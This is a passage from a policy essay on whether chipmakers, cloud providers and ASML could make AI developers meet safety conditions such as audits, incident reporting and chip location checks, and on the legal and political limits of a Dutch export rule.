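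Checking was weak in all four cases, mostly because the person supplying the information wanted the sale to go through. It improved when somebody with no stake in the sale could test that information, as NIST will do with DNA companies, or could see every seller's records at once. A clause in a chip contract that lets a developer certify its own safety would have the same flaw as the oil cap. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes an approach that takes less work than investigating everyone. Sellers verify every customer's identity but look into the purpose only when an order contains a worrying sequence. Chip firms could similarly ask detailed questions only of the few customers that buy or rent enough computing power to train a frontier model.

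Chip firms' biggest advantage over insurers and distributors is that they are harder to replace. Russia got round Western insurers by buying second-hand ships, but no AI developer can buy a second-hand factory that makes today's best AI chips. A new one takes years to build, costs tens of billions of dollars and needs ASML's machines. Cloud providers are easier to replace, because a developer turned away by one can go to another within days, just as a pharmacy could call a second wholesaler.

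## What safety conditions could a chip seller set, and how could it check them?

The oil price cap relied on signed statements. To avoid doing the same, a chip firm would need to set conditions that leave evidence someone other than the developer can examine. Possible conditions are listed below, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Condition | Evidence a seller could ask for | Who could judge it |
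| --- | --- | --- |
| A named owner and location | Company records, data-centre addresses, serial numbers | The seller's staff, with spot checks by auditors or BIS |
| A published safety framework | The document itself | Anyone can see that it exists, but judging its quality takes experts |
| A yearly outside audit | A certificate from an approved auditor | The auditor |
| Incident reporting | A written procedure and a yearly confirmation that the developer has made all required reports | A regulator |
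| Security of model weights | Results of break-in attempts by a hired security firm | Security specialists |
| Notice of very large training runs | Cloud bills and usage logs | Cloud providers, and a body that can add up their figures |
| Limits on what is trained | Training data and records | Nobody can do so reliably yet |

### What each condition would involve

A seller can learn much about a buyer from documents. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that exporters collect the registration number, parent companies, main shareholders, directors and data-centre addresses of any suspicious customer, then run the names through screening software. The main weakness of these checks is that smugglers can buy through front companies. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS,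 notes that a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it.

Inspectors can visit the address, but smugglers may show them dummy servers. In a 2026 case against three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors also allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. As a cheaper test, Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking a chip by its serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy. An owner whose chips are already in Shenzhen would struggle to get one back in time. One American supercomputing centre already replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year, so occasional requests should add little work. Those were older models, though, and removing a chip from one of Nvidia's newer 72-processor racks would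 be more disruptive.

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The number of companies with a published framework more than doubled in 2025, according to a report cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The leading developers already have one, so requiring one would change little by itself. It would mainly give an auditor written promises to hold the developer to.

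Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a scale of four levels of audit depth, proposed by other researchers. At the highest level, auditors visit at short notice, take hardware samples apart and look for active deception. Those researchers don't think that level is feasible yet, so a seller would have to choose a lower one. The seller should also ask for an audit of the company rather than of a single model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers update their models almost every week, so a certificate for one model would soon be out of date.

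Incident reporting is harder to check because a developer that reports nothing for a year may have had no incidents or may have hidden them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, and a California law signed in September 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report critical ones. A chip firm could ask its customers to confirm each year that they have made every report such laws require, and treat a false statement as a breach of contract. The chip firm shouldn't receive the reports itself, because it also supplies the developer's competitors and the reports may describe flaws the developer hasn't fixed.

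To show that its model weights are secure, a developer could hire specialists to try to steal them, then share a summary of the results with the chip seller. A failed attempt only shows that those specialists could not steal the weights at the time. Chip firms have some relevant expertise, since their products can encrypt a model while it runs.

Cloud providers can estimate the size of a training run from their own bills. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

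total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of use

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If the developer achieves 40 percent of that, the chips together do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and will pass 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Software can also detect training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a test in which it was 95 percent accurate, but nobody has systematically tried it on customers who disguise their work.

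A limit on what developers train, such as a ban on models for designing pathogens, would be the most direct safety rule but the hardest to check. Two models with completely different purposes can use the same chips for the same number of hours. A seller could compare a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, but Avellar and Grunewald rate that check as low in effectiveness. They add that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptional amounts of computing power. Researchers have proposed that developers save copies of a model during training so that inspectors can replay parts of the training. Ansari found no system that could do this for a frontier model at an acceptable cost.

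A chip firm could set the first three conditions now, and also require notice of large training runs once cloud providers have agreed how to count them.

### An audit clause on its way from Nvidia to OpenAI

A clause requiring a yearly audit might read:

> The Buyer shall not let any customer use more than 10,000 H100 equivalents unless an approved auditor has certified, within the past twelve months, that the customer has followed its published safety framework. The limit applies to the customer's total across all sites and subsidiaries. The Buyer shall include this clause in every contract to resell or rent out the products.

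Nvidia would put the safety clause into its contract with a server maker such as Dell. Dell would repeat it when it sold the servers to a cloud provider such as Oracle, and Oracle would repeat it when it rented them to OpenAI. OpenAI would hire an auditor, keep the full report and give Oracle a one-page certificate. Oracle could then confirm directly to Nvidia that the certificate was valid. Each contract should also give Nvidia the right to enforce the clause, because otherwise it could act only against Dell, its own customer.

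Nvidia already alerts customers to rules about whom they serve. In November 2026, it warned them that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits under the new remote-access rule, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

The threshold of 10,000 chips would apply only to large users. A data centre with that many H100s uses about 10 megawatts, and satellites can reliably detect data centres above that size, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A customer over the limit would therefore struggle to hide its chips if they were all in one place.

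The clause could fail in four situations.

**Resale.** A few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. If a reseller leaves the audit clause out of its contract, its customer hasn't agreed to an audit. A contract binds only the companies that accept it, whereas export law also applies to later owners of the goods. Nvidia couldn't use its patents to bind later owners, because the US Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells the product. But Nvidia licenses its software rather than selling it, so it can set conditions on the software's use. In late 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce gaming cards' software to forbid most use in data centres. It could similarly license its data-centre software only to customers that comply with the audit clause.

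**Rental.** A developer could stay below the limit by splitting its rentals between cloud providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The largest developers use too many chips to avoid the clause this way. OpenAI, with its 1.74 million H100 equivalents, would have needed at least 174 providers. The loophole matters more for a developer that needs only 50,000 H100 equivalents.

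**Chips already owned.** The clause would cover only chips sold under it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Nvidia could require buyers of new chips to apply the clause to their old ones too. That would work on a cloud provider that wanted to expand, but not on an owner that already had enough chips. Customers would also resist changes to existing contracts. Asian operators warned of commercial difficulties even over Nvidia's 51 percent rule, which applied only to new contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026).

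**Developers who design their own chips.** A clause in Nvidia's contracts would not cover Google DeepMind's work on TPUs. If TSMC instead required Broadcom to pass the clause on to Google, then Google, as the cloud provider, would have to check whether its own AI laboratory had a certificate, so somebody outside Google would need to confirm that it did.

### What a seller can do about a breach

Suppose OpenAI's certificate expires and it doesn't get a new one. Nvidia can't take the chips back, because the cloud providers own them, and Nvidia says they have no remote off-switch. Nvidia's main sanctions depend on what its customers still want from it.

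If a customer breaks the conditions, a seller such as Nvidia can refuse or delay the customer's next order, and even a short delay hurts a fast-growing developer. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can also serve other customers first. Lowering a customer's priority is easier to reverse than a refusal and less likely to end up in court. But it is also easier to abuse, because outsiders can't tell whether a late delivery is a punishment, a favour to a competitor or the result of a problem at the factory.

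Nvidia could also withdraw engineering help, spare parts or software updates, which would affect chips already in use, but slowly. At a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose only about 450 in the first year if it got no spares. Losing new software would hurt more, because updates can make the same chips run faster. Nvidia should still send security updates, because withholding them would make it easier to steal models from a developer it already considered careless.

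A cloud provider can act much faster because it still controls the chips. Ansari notes that providers already routinely suspend customers' accounts. Oracle could cut OpenAI off within minutes, but that would interrupt service for everyone who uses OpenAI's products. A more reasonable contract would require Oracle to stop supplying additional chips first, and to reduce the existing supply only if the developer still had no certificate after several months. Supply should resume as soon as the developer passes an audit, to give the developer a reason to arrange one.

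### What the chips could check

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware that reports on or limits how the chip is used. Some could let a seller check a condition without relying on the customer's paperwork, and some would let the seller act on chips it had already sold.

**Location checks** measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a key that only it holds and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. An answer within 5 milliseconds would show that the chip was not in Shenzhen.

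A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Servers have to allow for such delays, and a smuggler with a fast private line could exploit this to make a chip seem closer than it is. A hacker who controlled one of the servers could also falsify the measurements. A seller learns nothing from the check while chips are in a lorry or warehouse. Still, Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective and report that somebody has already built a basic version for the H100. Nvidia is developing its own version for its Blackwell chips, as part of the software behind Fleet Intelligence.

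The industry has reportedly given conflicting answers about whether such checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, the congressman who proposed time-limited licences for chips, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster co-sponsored the bill and had nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not comment. But the company's work on location checks makes his account believable.

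**Signed firmware** stops an owner from removing such a function. Firmware is the basic software that controls a chip. The manufacturer signs each approved version, and at startup the chip runs only firmware with a valid signature. The chip can also send an outsider a signed report of which version it is running. The H100 already does both, and iPhones use a similar method to block unauthorised software. Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from one another. They do not stop an owner with the right equipment from physically attacking the processor.

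**Usage metering** counts the operations a chip performs. The H100 has counters that could do this, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner may be able to tamper with them through the firmware. More secure designs would give each chip an allowance that shrank as the chip worked. When the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop unless the owner got a new licence. In a version RAND researchers described, the chip would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed.

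Another proposal would spread up to 10,000 small locks across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use up to about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that the locks would need to be bigger to resist common attacks, such as working out a secret key from tiny changes in power use.

**Flexible designs** would put a second processor in a sealed case beside the AI chip. This processor would monitor every instruction and all the data entering or leaving the chip, and could enforce any rules the responsible authorities had agreed, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The authorities could later change the rules without replacing the chip. If somebody opened the case, the processor would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip. The best-known version is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees).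 Its designers are confident that some version is possible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security.

Ansari's April 2026 paper rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. The table lists those most useful to a chip seller and includes later news on location checks.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness against a determined owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud bills and logs | Exists | The customer can split its work between providers |
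| Physical inspection | Exists | The owner can stage the visit |
| Signed firmware | Exists on the H100, but for cloud security | Physical attack |
| Location check by signal delay | Basic prototype, with Nvidia's version in development | Private lines or a hacked server |
| Usage metering on the chip | Needs research | Nobody has built and tested a secure version |
| Licences that slow or stop a chip | Needs research | Same |
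| Flexible designs such as FlexHEG | Needs research | High security could take several years |
| Several governments approving each large training run | Speculative | No prototype |

These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so they could miss progress inside chip firms, but the general pattern is convincing. Tools for showing who has a chip, and where, are ready or nearly ready, while tools for showing or limiting what it is doing are not.

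How much security a chip needs depends on who owns it. Ansari thinks ordinary companies would mostly look for software flaws, which existing protections can in principle address. Well-funded criminals could also extract secret keys with equipment they can buy. A government could take a chip apart in a laboratory, although doing this to thousands of chips would be prohibitively expensive. Conditional sales are aimed mostly at companies such as OpenAI and Meta, which have contracts, shareholders and staff who might report them, so a mechanism too weak for a treaty with China might be enough for these companies.

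Chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the more ambitious mechanisms, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. The second stage may take less time than that, because total computing power is growing so fast that new chips could provide most of it within a year.

Ansari also doubts that companies would change their hardware voluntarily. Fleet Intelligence is only software, and even that took heavy political pressure. A government that wanted metering or licences built into chips would probably have to require them by law or offer something in return.

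### Safety-conditioned exports

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, suggests letting chip firms sell their products in more countries if they build auditable controls into them. Gomes would rely on the chip rather than on the buyer's promises, so that even a hostile buyer would have to work within the chip's limits.

The paper proposes three initial rules:

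- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only on approved hardware, so that nobody could secretly copy them.
- Chips would check in regularly with an oversight body, and would lose some of their functions if they missed the deadline.

The first rule would give regulators notice of large training runs without relying on the developer. It is also the most practical, although it needs secure metering that doesn't exist yet. The second is much further off because the methods Gomes cites for it run on ordinary processors, and one has been demonstrated moving a program with only 16 kilobytes of data, while a frontier model can take up terabytes. None of the rules would require a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities, so they would support an audit but couldn't replace one.

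The idea of rewarding safer chips is older than this paper. In October 2023 BIS asked for ideas on hardware that could limit the training of dangerous models, and said it might exempt such chips from some controls. CNAS recommended in 2024 that the Commerce Department publish a list of security features and promise not to apply new restrictions to chips that had them. That would give Nvidia a commercial reason to develop the features, at little cost to the government.

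But wider access is useful only if foreign customers want the chips. Gomes cites a warning that even allied countries might avoid chips that someone else could switch off. The framework also offers little to the American developers that train most frontier models, because they mostly train them in the United States.

### Ball's objection

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued in his 2025 paper that controlling chips is a poor way to regulate AI inside the United States. Governments have used chip controls to keep computing power from adversaries, and he thinks it would be senseless to restrict their own economies in the same way. They could instead require chips that inspect what they are computing and block harmful uses, which would help developers who publish their model weights and so can't monitor how people use them. But Ball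 thinks this requirement would put a government-mandated security flaw into every advanced AI chip, and at worst a back door for surveillance.

Ball's example is a US law that requires telephone companies to make wiretaps possible for the police. Chinese hackers who broke into American telephone networks appear to have used that access. He adds that monitored chips could push some AI use into an underground market, since people can already run sophisticated models on their own computers. Nvidia made a similar argument against back doors and off-switches in August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it about the security of its H20 chip.

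The first part of the objection applies only weakly to conditional sales, because a developer that passed its audit could buy as many chips as before. Ball himself writes that governing often means rewarding compliance, for example with easier access to a market. He also supports a proposal to give large data centres faster federal permits if they meet strict cybersecurity standards. Offering earlier chip deliveries to audited developers would work similarly.

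The security argument is stronger, but it depends on the mechanism. An audit clause doesn't change the chip, and a location check reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing. CNAS contrasts two earlier pieces of security hardware to show that design matters. Apple's Secure Enclave keeps unauthorised software off a phone without giving officials access to its contents. The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed for encrypting communications, had a built-in way for officials to read private data.

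Gomes accepts that governments could misuse controls on chips and proposes several protections. No single government or company could slow down or disable a chip, auditors could inspect a permanent record of every intervention, and the rules would expire unless somebody renewed them. These protections would make political abuse harder, but they do less about Ball's other worry, that hackers will find a flaw in the mechanism itself. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a well-known system for protecting programs from the computer they run on, even though Intel had a strong incentive to make it secure.

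Ball's objection is therefore a good reason not to build remote off-switches or sealed monitoring processors into every chip until outsiders have spent years trying to break them. It is a much weaker argument against audits, identity checks and simple location checks, which would be enough for most of the conditions a seller could realistically set now.

### Who should judge safety?

Nvidia could judge whether a customer's hardware is where it should be and running approved firmware, but it lacks similar expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities.

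The chip seller also has money at stake when it judges a developer. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and two months later it committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic. If Nvidia refused to supply either company, it would lose sales and damage its own investment. It might be lenient with developers it partly owns and strict with their competitors. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10 percent of the company, for a cent each if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rose enough. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents it TPUs and competes with it.

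An independent certifier would remove much of the problem, because the seller would only have to check that a certificate was valid. Ball's own proposal could provide one. Under his plan, the government would license private bodies to certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball wants several certifiers so that they compete to find better methods. A chip firm could accept a certificate from any of them, though this would put much more pressure on developers to take part than Ball intends.

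If certifiers compete for business, developers may choose the most lenient one. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are hired affects how truthfully they report. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported illegal emissions as legal. When economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their work, the auditors became far more truthful and the factories cut their pollution. AI developers could similarly pay into a fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors. That would be harder with only a handful of qualified firms, some of which might already work for the developers.

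Such a system would take time to build. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS doesn't yet accredit auditors even to check where chips are, a much simpler job than judging a model. At first, a seller might have to accept any auditor from a short published list.

A certifier also can't make the seller act. If OpenAI's certificate expired, Nvidia would still have to decide to hold back an order from one of its best customers, and it could find reasons not to. A government could take that choice away by requiring a valid certificate, through export licences for chips sold abroad and through a domestic law for chips used at home. Nvidia would then break the law if it shipped the order.

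## Could one cooperating country do it alone?

A government other than the American one could require a safety certificate. Some people who worry about AI have suggested that the Netherlands or the European Union could set the condition, because ASML is Dutch and has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. ASML would sell to and service only chip factories whose chips went to compliant AI developers, so one jurisdiction would reach the whole industry without a treaty.

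The idea has several advantages. A rule imposed on Nvidia would miss Google's chips, but a rule imposed on ASML would cover both companies' chips, because TSMC makes them with ASML's machines. It would also partly reach Huawei, since Chinese factories print its chips on older ASML machines. A developer could not escape by moving to a country with looser laws, because it would need the same chips there. European governments are also more willing than Washington to regulate AI, though few leading developers are in Europe.

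*The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to*, a forum post, adds that the German company Carl Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, so two irreplaceable suppliers are in the EU. In July 2026 Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten similarly proposed, in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*, letting ASML sell its best machines only to law-abiding organisations whose AI work is safe, peaceful, sustainable and under democratic control. Van Gerven (2026) replied in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports* that their concerns were justified but that only international agreements could put meaningful limits on AI.

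Supporters of the idea acknowledge several difficulties. The Dutch government, not the EU, decides on export licences. The United States claims control over many foreign products that contain only a little American technology. Few politicians in European capitals see AI as a strategic issue, so campaigners would first have to persuade them that it is. ASML might also threaten to leave. But a weaker Atlantic alliance could make European governments more willing to act without Washington.

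### From a Dutch licence to an AI developer

The rule would have to pass through at least four contracts. The table shows what each party would do if the condition were the yearly outside audit described earlier.

| Party | What it would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Dutch trade minister | License machines for TSMC only if TSMC accepts the audit rule for all its factories |
| ASML | Put the rule in its sales and service contracts, and hold back machines or parts if the minister finds a breach |
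| TSMC | Refuse AI-chip orders from any designer that has not accepted the rule |
| Nvidia | Put a flow-down clause in its contracts with server makers and cloud providers |
| Cloud provider | Ask each large tenant for a valid certificate |
| AI developer | Hire an approved auditor and pass the audit |

TSMC's part is easier than it looks because a few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, and the American rule on chip factories already requires TSMC to vet its design customers. The Dutch part is harder. ASML says it can account for every EUV machine it has installed through remote monitoring, but a machine's location doesn't show who will use the chips made with it. The Dutch minister would have to rely on certificates from companies that have no contract with the Dutch government or ASML.

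Maheshwari and Barten mainly want to keep ASML's machines from Terafab, a chip venture planned by Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI. This would avoid most of this chain, because ASML would be dealing almost directly with the developer. A new factory also has no installed machines to fall back on. But Terafab is a flagship American project, so a Dutch refusal to supply it would provoke the US government far more than a clause in TSMC's contract would.

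### New machines and servicing

ASML could withhold new machines or stop servicing the ones it has already sold. A ban on sales would probably take about a year to affect the supply of chips, because a new EUV machine takes months to install and test, and a wafer then spends several more months in production. Even then, TSMC would lose growth rather than existing output, because its old machines would keep running. TSMC could also protect its AI customers by giving them capacity that it now uses for phone chips.

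China's experience suggests how long a factory can manage without new equipment. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for three years of expansion. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, forecasts that the several hundred DUV machines in China would be able to print millions of high-end chips for Huawei's AI processors in 2026.

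Stopping service would hurt sooner. According to IO+, yields (the share of chips that work) at Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. EUV machines are more delicate because they make light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, which wears out nearby parts. TSMC's EUV output would probably suffer within months, depending on how many spare parts it had and how much of the maintenance its own engineers could do.

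| What ASML withholds | Estimated time until chip output suffers | What the factory loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New EUV machines | About a year | Growth |
| Parts and service for DUV machines | 12 to 18 months | Existing output, gradually |
| Parts and service for EUV machines | Several months | Existing output, including the best AI chips |

Withholding servicing is the stronger threat, but it is very indiscriminate. The machines that print Nvidia's processors also print chips for phones and laptops. If ASML stopped servicing TSMC's machines because one AI developer had failed an audit, hundreds of other companies would lose supplies. TSMC might also reasonably doubt that ASML would carry out the threat, because TSMC is its largest customer. Delaying TSMC's next few machines would be a more believable penalty, though a slower one.

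### Who decides, and could AI safety be a legal reason?

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters apply for a licence through Dutch Customs, and the Dutch minister for foreign trade makes the final decision. Sales to other EU countries need no licence. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, quote the European Commission admitting that it lacks the legal power to adopt uniform export controls. EU law can make member states require an export licence for a product, but a government may then approve every application. Sanctions would go further, but all 27 governments would have to agree to them. The EU could also amend its export law, but that requires a qualified majority of governments and the approval of the European Parliament, and usually takes several years.

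That law, Regulation 2021/821, covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. EUV machines are on its common list, so ASML already needs a licence to send one to Taiwan. Officials deciding on a licence must consider national security and foreign policy, the buyer's intended use and the risk of diversion, and they can attach conditions. A narrow safety condition could fit within these powers.

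But an EU-wide authorisation lets companies export most listed goods to a few close partners, including the United States and Japan. Unless the EU changed that authorisation, ASML could keep sending EUV machines to factories in Arizona without an individual Dutch licence, and TSMC could avoid the condition by expanding there.

Article 9 lets a member state require a licence for products outside the common list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to control some DUV machines. Once the Commission has published one country's list, other member states may require licences based on it (University of Liège, 2023). Germany could therefore choose to stop a Dutch-controlled machine from leaving the EU through a German port.

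Nobody has tested in court whether AI safety counts as public security. In *Werner* and *Leifer* (1995), the EU's top court read the term broadly enough to include a serious disturbance to foreign relations or to the peaceful coexistence of nations. The Dutch government also took a broad view in 2023. In an explanatory memorandum quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), it argued that advanced chips could help to develop weapons of mass destruction, so uncontrolled exports of the machines that make them affected public security.

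A model that helped somebody make a biological weapon would pose a similar danger, so a condition requiring tests for that ability has a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge. A condition about job losses or biased answers would have a much smaller chance. Even the condition on weapons tests would have to be proportionate, and a judge might ask why the government was restricting a chipmaking machine because of what a company four contracts away might do with some of the chips.

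Servicing is a separate problem. A spare part needs a licence if it is a controlled product, but an ASML engineer who lives in Taiwan and repairs a machine there is providing a service. Allen and Goldston explain that EU law controls services only when they support weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The minister could still restrict servicing by licensing a new machine only if the contract obliged ASML to stop servicing a factory that broke the rule.

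Restricting sales could also break world trade law. Trade lawyer Anna-Alexandra Marhold argued that Dutch export restrictions aimed at China probably broke World Trade Organization rules (*Anna-Alexandra Marhold in Dutch newspaper NRC*, Leiden University, 2023). Restricting sales to Taiwan could be even harder to defend, because the national security exception mainly covers arms, nuclear material, and wars or similar emergencies.

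The Netherlands might also lack the staff to check AI laboratories. Bits&Chips' *ASML deserved better*, an editorial in a Dutch technology magazine, argued that the government lacks both the capacity and the expertise to vet exports of every component in a lithography machine. The editorial was a response to a Dutch television investigation, which found that ASML had sold a component to a Chinese military research institute in 2024. According to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*, the government replied that not all components require a licence. If the editorial is right about the government's capacity and expertise, the government would need a lot of help to inspect laboratories as well.

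### Whose policy has the Netherlands been following?

The Dutch government has shown that it can restrict ASML's sales, but so far it has done so only after pressure from Washington.

*Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024) describes how the Netherlands approved the export of an EUV machine to China in 2018. American officials objected and reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the dangers. Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, and the machine never went to China. A Dutch defence ministry memo from October 2020, which Allen and Goldston quote, mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, the Netherlands' most important security partner.

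| Date | Dutch decision | What Washington had done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Blocked the EUV machine for China | Pressed Dutch leaders and shared intelligence |
| September 2023 | Required licences for the more advanced DUV machines | Imposed its own controls in October 2022, then reportedly made a deal with the Netherlands and Japan |
| September 2024 | Extended the requirement to less advanced DUV machines | Already controlled some of these sales itself |
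| April 2025 | Added some measuring and inspection equipment | Had exempted the Netherlands from a new rule because it could impose such controls itself |

Dutch ministers have insisted that the decisions were their own. Announcing the 2024 measure, Reinette Klever said she had "made this decision for reasons of security", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). But Dirk Beljaarts, the economics minister from her own party, suspected that "other interests" were also involved, NL Times' *Disagreements among PVV ministers over ASML export restrictions* (2024) reported. The measure also gave the Netherlands back some control, because ASML now applied to The Hague rather than Washington for licences for two of its machines.

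The Dutch were slower than the Americans, and the delay helped Chinese buyers. The government announced its first DUV controls in March 2023 but did not enforce them until September. Allen and Goldston cite customs data showing that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July that year, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A safety condition announced six months ahead would give TSMC the same chance to stock up on parts.

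Dutch officials have become more resistant since then. Washington was already pressing them in April 2024 to stop ASML from servicing advanced machines in China, according to *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024). CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) objected that ASML was still selling to Chinese companies and servicing their equipment.

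The MATCH Act, the American bill that would make allies copy US controls on chipmaking machines, has since turned the disagreement into an open dispute. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML's finance chief warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. The softened version of the act in December's defence bill does not go as far as a full ban.

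The Dutch government's arguments against the MATCH Act would also weigh against regulating AI developers through ASML. It objects to one country's export law applying in another, and it prefers voluntary cooperation and case-by-case licences. A Dutch rule on how the customers of TSMC's customers train AI models in Texas would also apply in other countries. The Netherlands is defending ASML's freedom to sell, and no Dutch government has yet restricted the company for reasons of its own.

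### The Nexperia test

In 2025 the Netherlands intervened in another chip company, Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by a Chinese company, Wingtech. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips, and car makers use hundreds of them in every vehicle.

On 30 September 2025 the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that the government had never used. It let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. He feared that the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a trustee's control. The United States was involved here too. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to avoid US trade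 restrictions.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Within weeks Honda had stopped a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, and European suppliers were reducing workers' hours.

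The Netherlands could not end the shortage by itself. China began allowing civilian shipments after President Trump and President Xi agreed a wider trade truce at the end of October. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, but the court's measures stayed in force.

The company is still split. Nexperia's European side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in October 2025, and the Chinese side found other suppliers. A Chinese state newspaper quotes the Chinese side's top executive as saying that it reached mass production on larger wafers in less than 11 months (Zhang, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, 2026). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal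 Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). The officials the court put in charge are now looking for investors (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

This is a discouraging precedent for a country that might want to take on the AI industry. The Dutch government acted quickly and had a law to rely on, but it seems to have underestimated how fast China could hurt European car makers. The dispute mostly hurt companies that had no part in it, and they then pressed the government to settle.

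ASML would be in a stronger position than Nexperia. Its EUV machines don't depend on a plant in China, and nobody could replace them within 11 months. But Beijing could still punish the Netherlands if the safety condition also covered DUV machines, which ASML sells to Chinese factories. To limit retaliation, the Dutch government could apply the condition only to EUV machines, which China can't buy anyway, but then it wouldn't affect Huawei.

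### Taiwan and the United States

A Taiwanese rule would need one fewer contract than a Dutch rule to reach AI developers, since TSMC sells directly to the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. It could also be more precise, because TSMC can refuse one designer's order and still make chips for the others.

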